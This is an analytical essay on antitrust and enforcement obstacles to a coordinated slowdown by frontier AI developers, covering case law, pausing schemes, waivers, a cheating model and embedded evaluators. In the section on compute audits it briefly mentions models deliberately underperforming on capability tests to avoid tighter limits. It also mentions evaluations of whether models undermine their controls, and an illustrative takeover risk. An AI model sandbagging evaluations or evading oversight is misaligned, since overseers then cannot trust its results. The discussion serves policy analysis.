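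Conditional commitments work best when they name the other firms, the act and the date, but a plaintiff needs those same details to prove an agreement. Felstead makes the same point about verification and penalties for defection, which would make a pause more reliable but also easier to attack in court. The September exchange was a poor settlement because it was vague, and that vagueness is now the companies' best defense.

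### Did any slowdown hurt subscribers?

Even if there was an agreement, the plaintiffs must show how it harmed them. They filed six days after Amodei's essay, when an agreement could have delayed or worsened hardly any models. They argue that they pay for a service that keeps improving, so slower improvement makes each month's subscription worth less.

The theory has some support, since the Supreme Court accepted in 1979 that a consumer who overpays because of an illegal agreement has lost property. But a court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, whether subscribers would have received them at the same price, and how much the difference was worth to someone who could cancel at any time. To take invented figures, suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and an agreement made the service 5 percent less valuable for three months. Each would have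 lost $3, for a total of $30 million, which treble damages would raise to $90 million. Companies of this size could bear that, but a longer pause, or one that covered business customers, could cost them much more.

The autumn's events don't help the plaintiffs much. METR still found AI improving rapidly in November, which is hard to reconcile with an effective joint slowdown. Subscribers lost whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have offered them, but OpenAI cancelled it because of its own safety tests, and the plaintiffs say they accept that sort of individual decision.

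An injunction requires less proof. The plaintiffs would still have to prove the illegal agreement, but they need only show that it threatens to harm them, without putting a figure on past losses.

### Joint appeals to government

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that restricts all of them, or even one that hurts others. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence legislation, whatever the motive. In 1965, in a case about a miners' union and large coal companies, it extended this to lobbying executive officials.

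The doctrine protects much of what happened in 2026, including the employees' appeal to the US government and Amodei's request for government mediation. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation, or even an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs can probably still cite those requests as evidence of the purpose of other conduct, because the Court left room for protected lobbying to be used that way.

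The protection does not cover an agreement that takes effect without government action. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that they were petitioning the city, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against them under the per se rule, because the boycott itself restrained trade before any official acted. Four developers that stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position. They could write the bill and lobby for it together, but until it passed, each would have to decide alone how fast to train.

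Antitrust law gives movements more freedom than firms. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court held that the Constitution protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. The boycotters were customers seeking their rights, unlike the Washington lawyers, who were competitors seeking higher pay. Campaigners can therefore agree to boycott any developer that refuses to slow down, but developers can't safely agree with one another to give in.

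### Europe

The same companies sell in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Its examples include limiting technical development, so it covers a research slowdown more clearly than American law does. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. The Commission's guidelines also warn that competitors who respond to each other's public announcements may be reaching an understanding that way, which is close to what happened on September 12.

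Unlike the per se rule, Article 101 always lets companies argue for an exemption, but they must meet four conditions. The agreement has to improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than is indispensable, and leave real competition in the market. A pause would have most trouble meeting the first condition, because under EU rules progress usually means firms doing more research together. Its supporters would have to persuade a court that safer development counts as progress. They could not get a binding exemption in advance, because the Commission stopped granting individual ones in 2004 and companies now judge for themselves whether they qualify. Constantin notes that the only informal safe harbor the Commission has written since then for standards among competitors covers sustainability. She also notes that when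 Amodei asked the US government for a waiver, nobody had made any request to the EU.

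## How could an agreement be made lawful?

Developers could lower the legal risk of a slowdown by designing an agreement that looks less like a limit on output, or by getting the government to permit or require one. The best-developed design is a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023 as *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
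2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. During the pause, researchers investigate the dangerous capability and the developer adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can write a workable plan for a biological weapon. If it stopped alone, it could lose customers to rivals whose models are weeks from the same ability. Under the scheme those rivals stop too, so most of *R* disappears. A test result starts the pause, so no company has to volunteer to go first. The school desegregation order was a similar trigger for Atlanta's merchants, giving them all the same date.

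This kind of pause is also narrower than the one the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. A developer could keep selling its existing models and training any that do not resemble the one that failed.

### From public pressure to a signed agreement

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers promise nothing, and only public pressure makes them pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this, because a company that decides for itself has not agreed to anything with a competitor. It is also the weakest version in practice. The developer whose model failed may stop to avoid a scandal, but its rivals have no failed test to explain. Like the stores down the street from Woolworth's, they are under little pressure and could gain customers by carrying on.

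A voluntary promise can easily turn into an agreement. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other developer's consent to assist it (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and a court might treat one of those as an unlawful limit on output.

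In the version with a shared auditor, each developer signs its own contract with the same outside auditor and signs nothing with other developers. The auditor tests all of the developer's frontier models, and the developer promises to pause certain work if one of them fails or if the auditor reports that a competitor's model has failed.

Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output. *Interstate Circuit* suggests that separate contracts may not help much. The film distributors had no contract with one another either, but each knew that the others had received the same request. Developers would also know that their competitors had received the same request, since a promise to stop when a competitor fails a test makes little commercial sense unless the competitor has promised the same.

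The auditor helps the companies if it applies fixed tests and has no discretion, because they can then argue that the pause follows from a technical standard, and courts usually judge standard-setting under the rule of reason. With an auditor, the companies also don't have to show one another their training schedules. This arrangement could be nearly as strong in practice as a direct agreement, provided every developer near the frontier signs and the auditor has enough access to catch a dangerous model.

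The strictest voluntary version is a contract among the developers. They hire a third party to run the tests, promise to notify one another of failures, and commit to pause until their models are safe enough. Felstead warns that a court could apply the per se rule to this contract.

### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

The terms that would make a pause reliable are also the evidence a plaintiff needs. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire".

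| Feature | Why a pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Each developer can count on the others to stop | It proves the agreement and its terms |
| Notification | The others know when to stop | Competitors discussed unreleased products |
| Verification | Nobody can easily keep training in secret | Competitors monitored one another's output |
| Penalties | Defection does not pay | Competitors punished anyone who competed |

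Price-fixing cartels need the same features, because their members are also tempted to cheat. A court can tell a safety pause from a cartel only by looking at its purpose and effects, which the per se rule does not allow. Developers can drop some of these features to reduce the legal risk, but then each has less reason to believe the others will stop. An agreement strong enough to hold probably needs government protection.

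### What the government could offer

| Tool | Who has to act | What it covers | Could it protect a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on collaboration | Justice Department and FTC | How the agencies judge joint work | Only against suits by the agencies |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | One proposed plan | Only against the department, which can change its mind |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody for joint research, Congress for a slowdown | Joint research, testing and standards | Not as written |
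| Defense Production Act | President and attorney general | Voluntary agreements that help national defense | Possibly |
| Narrow waiver | Congress, to stop private suits | Whatever the waiver specifies | Only if it includes limits on pace |
| Binding statute | Congress | Every developer the law applies to | Yes |

In 2000 the two federal agencies issued guidelines on when competitors may work together. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered companies that together held no more than 20 percent of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts were close substitutes for it. A slowdown would have fit neither zone, because both required enough competitors to remain outside the collaboration, and a slowdown works only if nearly every frontier developer joins.

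The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several respondents wanted it to protect joint safety work among AI developers. Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. They issued similar guidance in 2014 for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

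New guidance would make a federal case less likely, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could have sued even if such guidance had been in place.

A developer can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. If it declines, the developer has drawn attention to its plan without getting any assurance. Felstead suggests this is one reason no AI developer had asked for a letter by late 2025. Even a favorable letter states only the department's current intentions. The procedure would suit the shared-auditor version better than a general slowdown, because the department could study a written list of tests and triggers.

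The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection because it binds the courts. Congress passed the original version in 1984, after companies complained that the threat of lawsuits was holding back joint research. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies can limit any damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, and may recover their legal fees if they win. In the earlier invented example, ten million subscribers who lost $3 each could collect $30 million instead of $90 million.

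The act probably covers joint safety tests and shared benchmarks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Felstead thinks fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased ones. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or supplies its products. It also excludes most limits on a member's other research, so it would not protect an agreement to train more slowly. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

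Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can already lawfully do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That is probably right for testing and incident reports, which do not limit output.

### Voluntary agreements for national defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest of any existing law to permitting a slowdown, and Felstead suggests it as a subject for future research. It lets the president consult an industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense. Companies that carry out an approved agreement get a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose.

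In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals. A slowdown would hold products back, but the section requires a defense purpose, and a government that saw uncontrolled AI as a threat to the country could probably find one. Developers could then write down names, dates and penalties with much less fear of a lawsuit, and Congress would not have to pass anything. But they would need a president who wanted a slowdown, and Trump has shown little sign of wanting one.

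### The request for a waiver

In September, Amodei asked for a waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. Companies could have used it to discuss tests and triggers, but an agreement to slow down might still have been illegal. AI companies seem to have sought a broader exemption elsewhere. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about one that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

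Regulators can promise not to sue, but only a law can stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress has passed narrow exemptions before. In 1990 it gave the television industry three years to write joint guidelines on violence without antitrust liability. Those talks were also about competitors supplying less of something that some customers wanted.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats or help one another deal with them. The Law Reform Institute based a draft AI bill on it. The bill would protect developers that share information or assistance to reduce a risk from a frontier model, and the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the idea. The bill would let one company warn the others that a model had failed a test, but a promise by the others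 to stop training is hard to describe as "information or assistance".

Stan reported that Altman thought OpenAI could begin without an exemption. Altman and Amodei may both have been right. A company can bring in outside evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission, and it can probably join competitors in safety tests. But a common limit on pace may need an exemption.

State lawmakers had asked for such a limit a week before Amodei's essay. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called on all the developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with terms the developers would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. This is essentially the strictest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but the letter gave developers no legal protection for it. A state can shield private companies from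 federal antitrust law only if it adopts their conduct as its own policy and actively supervises it.

The Trump administration was hostile to an exemption. On September 15, Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and said Trump would set AI policy. Law360 later reported that the administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. There seems to have been no formal refusal, but the companies had little reason to expect a waiver. Since Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, he may be more open to new guidance on joint research than to an exemption.

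### A law for every developer

In the fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a law or regulation requires developers to pause. A company that obeys the law has not conspired with its competitors, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. The government can also halt a single company's models. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's too.

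That same month Anthropic published a framework for a federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing so fast that making companies publish their safety practices is no longer enough. Amodei took this further in his November essay, which outlines a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI
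- pacing the frontier

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. A 60-day wait would allow at most six such cycles a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic's own 14-day wait allows up to 26. A developer could still make a large jump in each cycle, so the wait limits how often models help build their successors more than it limits how fast AI advances overall. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger" carefully, because a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by training a series of slightly stronger models.

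Amodei would also let the government block risky training, which is closer to Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But he calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

The law would reduce *R* more reliably than a waiver would, because a developer could not leave its customers an alternative by staying out. Like any American agreement, the law would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

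Congress may not pass any of this soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In June, Felstead had called a binding statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Would a waiver shelter a cartel?

A joint slowdown could be profitable even if it made nobody safer. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If they agree to train half as often, each saves $5 billion a year, and their customers have no better model to switch to. In the terms used for the merchants, *U* could be negative, because the savings could exceed the income lost from delayed models. The merchants' agreements raised less suspicion because they offered no such savings.

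Sacks has called the companies' proposals a bid for regulatory capture. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they favor structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they can form a cartel. Ferguson was especially worried about combining an exemption with new regulations, because the rules could keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing.

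Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. If all the companies had slowed equally, Anthropic would probably have stayed ahead. This is a good argument against a waiver that lets companies choose the terms, but a much weaker one against a law whose terms Congress sets.

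Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could form a cartel, arguing that Zuckerberg wants no part of one and that technology executives are too competitive by nature. If Hoffman is right, a voluntary slowdown is also unlikely to last, since Meta would hold out and the others would be tempted to defect. A waiver would then be less likely to enable a cartel, but also less likely to produce a lasting slowdown.

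In August, before the request for a waiver, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. His reply answers the fear that rules would ruin the industry, but established companies can thrive under rules that keep newcomers out.

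Felstead does not want a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies, and thinks any protection needs conditions that stop them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. A waiver could, for example, apply only after a failed safety test, expire after a few months, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. An independent evaluator could decide when the test had failed, so the companies could not call a pause whenever it suited them.

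Parts of Amodei's plan would also be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the federal law. If the legal waiting period worked like Anthropic's own, it would mainly restrict whichever company was ahead and help its competitors catch up. Audits and embedded evaluators could have the opposite effect, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for them more easily than a newcomer.

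## What would stop a developer from breaking an agreement?

Even if a joint slowdown were legal, a developer could agree to it and secretly keep training at full speed. Everyone could see whom a store was serving at its lunch counter, but a developer's rivals might not learn of the training run for months. By then the developer might have a better model than any of them.

### How long cheating can go unseen

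Economists treat this temptation as a repeated game, in which the same firms decide every month whether to keep their word. Three monthly profits matter:

- πc is what a developer earns while everyone complies.
- πd is what it earns while it cheats and the others have not noticed.
- πn is what it earns after the others find out and the agreement collapses.

Let L be the number of months before the others find out that a developer has broken the agreement, and let δ be the weight a developer puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next month counts as 9 this month.

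A developer that always complies earns πc every month, which is worth πc/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats earns πd for L months and πn from then on, which is worth

πd(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L πn/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for the agreement to last:

δ^L ≥ (πd − πc)/(πd − πn)

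The top of the fraction is what cheating adds to each month's profit, and the bottom is how far the cheater's monthly profit falls once the others find out. With invented figures of 15 for πd, 10 for πc and 6 for πn, the fraction is 5/9, or about 0.556. If δ is 0.9, δ^5 is 0.590, which is above the fraction, and δ^6 is 0.531, which is below it. The agreement therefore holds if detection takes five months but fails if it takes six. Complying is worth 100 in total, while cheating is worth about 97 with a five-month lag and 102 with a six-month lag.

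A company with a weight of 0.9 a month is very impatient by ordinary standards. One that discounted the future by 10 percent a year could tolerate a lag of about six years. But an AI developer may expect next year's market to look nothing like this year's. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, points out that very rapid progress makes the situation more like a game that companies play only once, which gives them less reason to cooperate. If δ falls to 0.8, the longest tolerable lag drops from five months to two. At 0.5, even one month is too long.

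### A lead that outlasts discovery

A store that broke a settlement would lose its extra customers once its rivals went back to segregation too. But a developer that broke an agreement would still have the model it had trained, and could use it to build the next one. Its profit after the agreement collapsed might then be higher than 6.

| Cheater's monthly profit after discovery (πn) | Longest lag the agreement survives |
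|---|---|
| 6 | Five months |
| 7 | Four months |
| 8 | Three months |
| 9 | One month |
| 10 | None |

When πn reaches 10, the fraction is 5/5, or 1, and no power of 0.9 is that large. The cheater earns 15 a month until the others notice, and afterwards earns exactly what it would have earned by complying, so it never loses by cheating, however quickly they catch it. This is why cheating that wins a lasting lead is harder to deter than cheating that steals a customer. Faster detection shortens the period of extra profit, but somebody also has to take away the lead or penalize the cheater.

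Nobody knows how close the real value is to 10. Askell and colleagues noted that if AI development became extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably grow over time.

### Releases, training runs and internal use

Releases are the easiest thing to check, because anyone can test a public model. In May 2026 the US government also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). But a developer may have been using a model internally for months before such an evaluation. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

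A large training run is hard to hide completely because it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks. Satellite photographs show data centers and their cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records proving that a declared training run had produced those snapshots. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret stock. Chipmakers would have to cooperate, so Nvidia's signature on the White House accord might be useful.

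In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a less technical approach, in which auditors inside each company would check how it divides its computing power. For example, a developer might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors could also use.

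A developer could get around such a rule in several ways. It could sell computing power to an outside company that generates training data and sends it back, train on records of its customers' conversations, or stockpile training data before a pause begins. It could also make its models do badly on purpose in capability tests so that the government does not tighten the limits. The AI Futures Project would ban the first two and thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance.

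A company's use of its own models for AI research is the hardest thing to observe, because it can happen entirely inside the company. As one option, the same group proposes allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with that research. Auditors could easily check a model's age, but they would still have to review its activity and decide what counted as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar difficulty, because much research improves both safety and capabilities.

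A company could also keep to every limit on its models while improving the software around them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pace, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work as embedded evaluators. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

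EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into each category.

The first big result came on November 5, when METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

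Outsiders could not have learned this from Anthropic's own publications. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In a separate review of that report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators with less access would have had trouble reaching either finding.

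The public has to take much of this on trust, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible and would apply under any agreement, because no company will show its research to competitors. Competitors could still rely on METR's verdict if they trusted METR.

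A more serious gap for an agreement on pace is that Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to establish how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny does not say why Anthropic dropped it. Auditors would need roughly this breakdown under the AI Futures Project's plan, but under a voluntary arrangement the company could withdraw it.

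METR's estimate is also too imprecise to enforce a speed limit. Its main measurement, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times its old rate, METR could not have said with much confidence that Anthropic had broken the promise. The measurement also drew on about a year of scores, but the agreement in the example fails if cheating goes unseen for six months. A developer that had a good research idea might look like a cheater, and its rivals might start racing again although nobody had broken the agreement. It would be safer to limit something evaluators can check directly, such as the start date of a training run or the age of the models a company uses for research.

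METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One member of the team did receive a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company but declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has some reason to soften its criticism, and a law that guaranteed access would remove that reason. Anthropic has said that by December 15 it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

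### Narrower access at OpenAI

On September 12, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, and presented them as a way to carry out the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Each assessor gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for a particular evaluation.

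Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so a developer that tried to hide a breach by refusing to confirm it would at least attract suspicion.

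METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. These assessments could all make the models safer, but none seems designed to find out how fast OpenAI is training.

The case is also a small test of what happens when a developer only partly keeps a public promise. Outsiders noticed the difference almost at once, and former OpenAI safety researchers objected to the conditions, but the only penalty so far seems to be criticism.

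### Developers outside the agreement

An outside developer can weaken an agreement even if every member is honest, because outsiders gain most when the members slow down. If outsiders reduce πc from 10 to 8 and leave the other profits unchanged, the fraction rises to 7/9 and the longest tolerable lag falls from five months to two. If they instead took 2 a month from each member whether or not it complied, all three profits would fall by 2 and the condition would not change.

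Chinese companies are the most important outsiders. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States set limits it could sustain even if China did nothing. It could then tighten them if China adopted similar rules and relax them if China sped up, a conditional commitment between governments. As an illustration, the group supposed that AI development at full speed carried a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that rules of this kind could reduce it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. The example suggests the group thinks a slowdown by one country would be worthwhile but would still leave an enormous risk.

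Another weakness of an agreement that lasts only as long as the American lead is that its members can foresee when it will end. In the last month, none of them has any future cooperation to lose by cheating. If each expects the others to cheat then, it has less reason to comply in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month. An uncertain end date would help, perhaps one that depended on how quickly Chinese models were improving.

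Talks between the US and Chinese governments have not produced anything that would bring Chinese developers into an agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded in a footnote. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit anyone's training or let inspectors into a data center. Amodei wants safety talks to continue alongside chip export controls, which would slow Chinese developers without their consent.

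Unlike secret training, the release of an open-weight model is public from the first day, but nobody can undo it. If a developer outside the agreement published a model as good as the members' best, the members' customers could switch to it permanently, and anyone the members had refused to serve for safety reasons could use it too. A departing member could do the same. Penalties after the release would come too late, so any agreement would need evaluators to check for such a release beforehand.

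### Who would punish a breach?

In the model, **rivals** punish a cheater by abandoning the agreement. They need no contract or court to do this. Each can lawfully decide on its own to speed up again, whereas joint penalties carry the legal risks of a cartel. But racing also cuts the rivals' own profits from 10 to 6, so a cheater might gamble that they would rather forgive it.

**Customers** are unlikely to stop a developer from breaking an agreement. Askell and colleagues observed that buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't pay less for a risky one. They are even less likely to punish a developer for breaking an agreement to slow down, because the breach gives them a better model. The subscribers in *Buist* sued over models they said were improving too slowly.

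**Staff** would often be the first to know about a breach. To hide a large training run, a developer would need many engineers to keep quiet, and the July letter showed how many people in the industry want a slower pace. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their chips, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Employees could also quit, and candidates could refuse to join. But staff who own shares would have a reason to go along with a breach, because they would profit from their company's lead.

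**Protesters** could concentrate their pressure on a developer that broke the agreement, as they could on one that refused to join, but they would first have to find out about the breach. Lunch-counter picketers could check whether a counter was complying by going inside and ordering coffee, but protesters outside an AI company depend on evaluators or whistleblowers for that information. Redactions therefore weaken protesters too.

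**The state** could impose the only penalty large enough to offset a lasting lead. If πn is 10 and the others discover the cheating after three months, the cheater has gained 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55 in today's terms. A fine due on discovery would have to exceed 18.6, nearly two months of ordinary profit, to make cheating unprofitable. After six months it would have to exceed 44. If the government caught only half of all cheaters, the fines would have to double. The government could instead forbid the company to use or sell the model until its rivals had caught up, which would remove the head start directly.

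The White House accord carries no such penalty, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of signing that the White House was considering making it legally binding. Legal force would help with audits, but a regulator could not use the accord to punish a company for training too fast, because it does not cover speed. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also want to reach the market first, do not keep cutting safety to beat each other. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces make drugmakers bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

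### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on responsible development. They had in mind companies that cooperate on safety while still competing in other ways, but the list also applies to a slowdown. The scores are rough judgments of the situation in December 2026.

| Condition | What it means for a slowdown | Score |
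|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each developer expects the others to comply | Weak |
| Shared Upside | All gain a lot if all comply | Moderate |
| Low Exposure | A developer loses little if it complies and the others do not | Good for audits and short delays, poor for a long pause |
| Low Advantage | A developer gains little by cheating while the others comply | Weak |
| Shared Downside | All lose a lot if nobody complies | Strong in principle |

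Trust is weak because evaluators have had deep access to Anthropic for only a few months, and OpenAI has offered less access than its chief executive promised. Trust could improve quickly if the next reports included checks of computing power and if Google, Meta and SpaceX accepted similar evaluators.

An agreement would give developers time to make models safer and some savings on training. This shared benefit is only moderate because Chinese developers could use the same time to catch up.

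Delaying work harms a company less than many people expected, at least when the delay is short. Anthropic postponed a training run for six weeks and its shares rose. A company could limit what it stands to lose from a rival's cheating by agreeing to a series of short slowdowns, each starting only after evaluators confirm that the others complied with the previous one. If a rival cheated, the company would lose weeks instead of a year.

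Low Advantage is the condition furthest from being met. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic, a developer that kept using its best models for research while its competitors held back could gain a great deal in a few months. Limits on using the best models for research would therefore protect an agreement more than limits on releases.

The companies' leaders say that an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe. If they believe it, each should be willing to give up a good deal to avoid one. But a company that cheated and gained a lasting lead might end up richer than its rivals after the agreement collapsed. A disaster would still hurt the cheater along with everyone else, though it can see its lead now and may doubt that the disaster will come.
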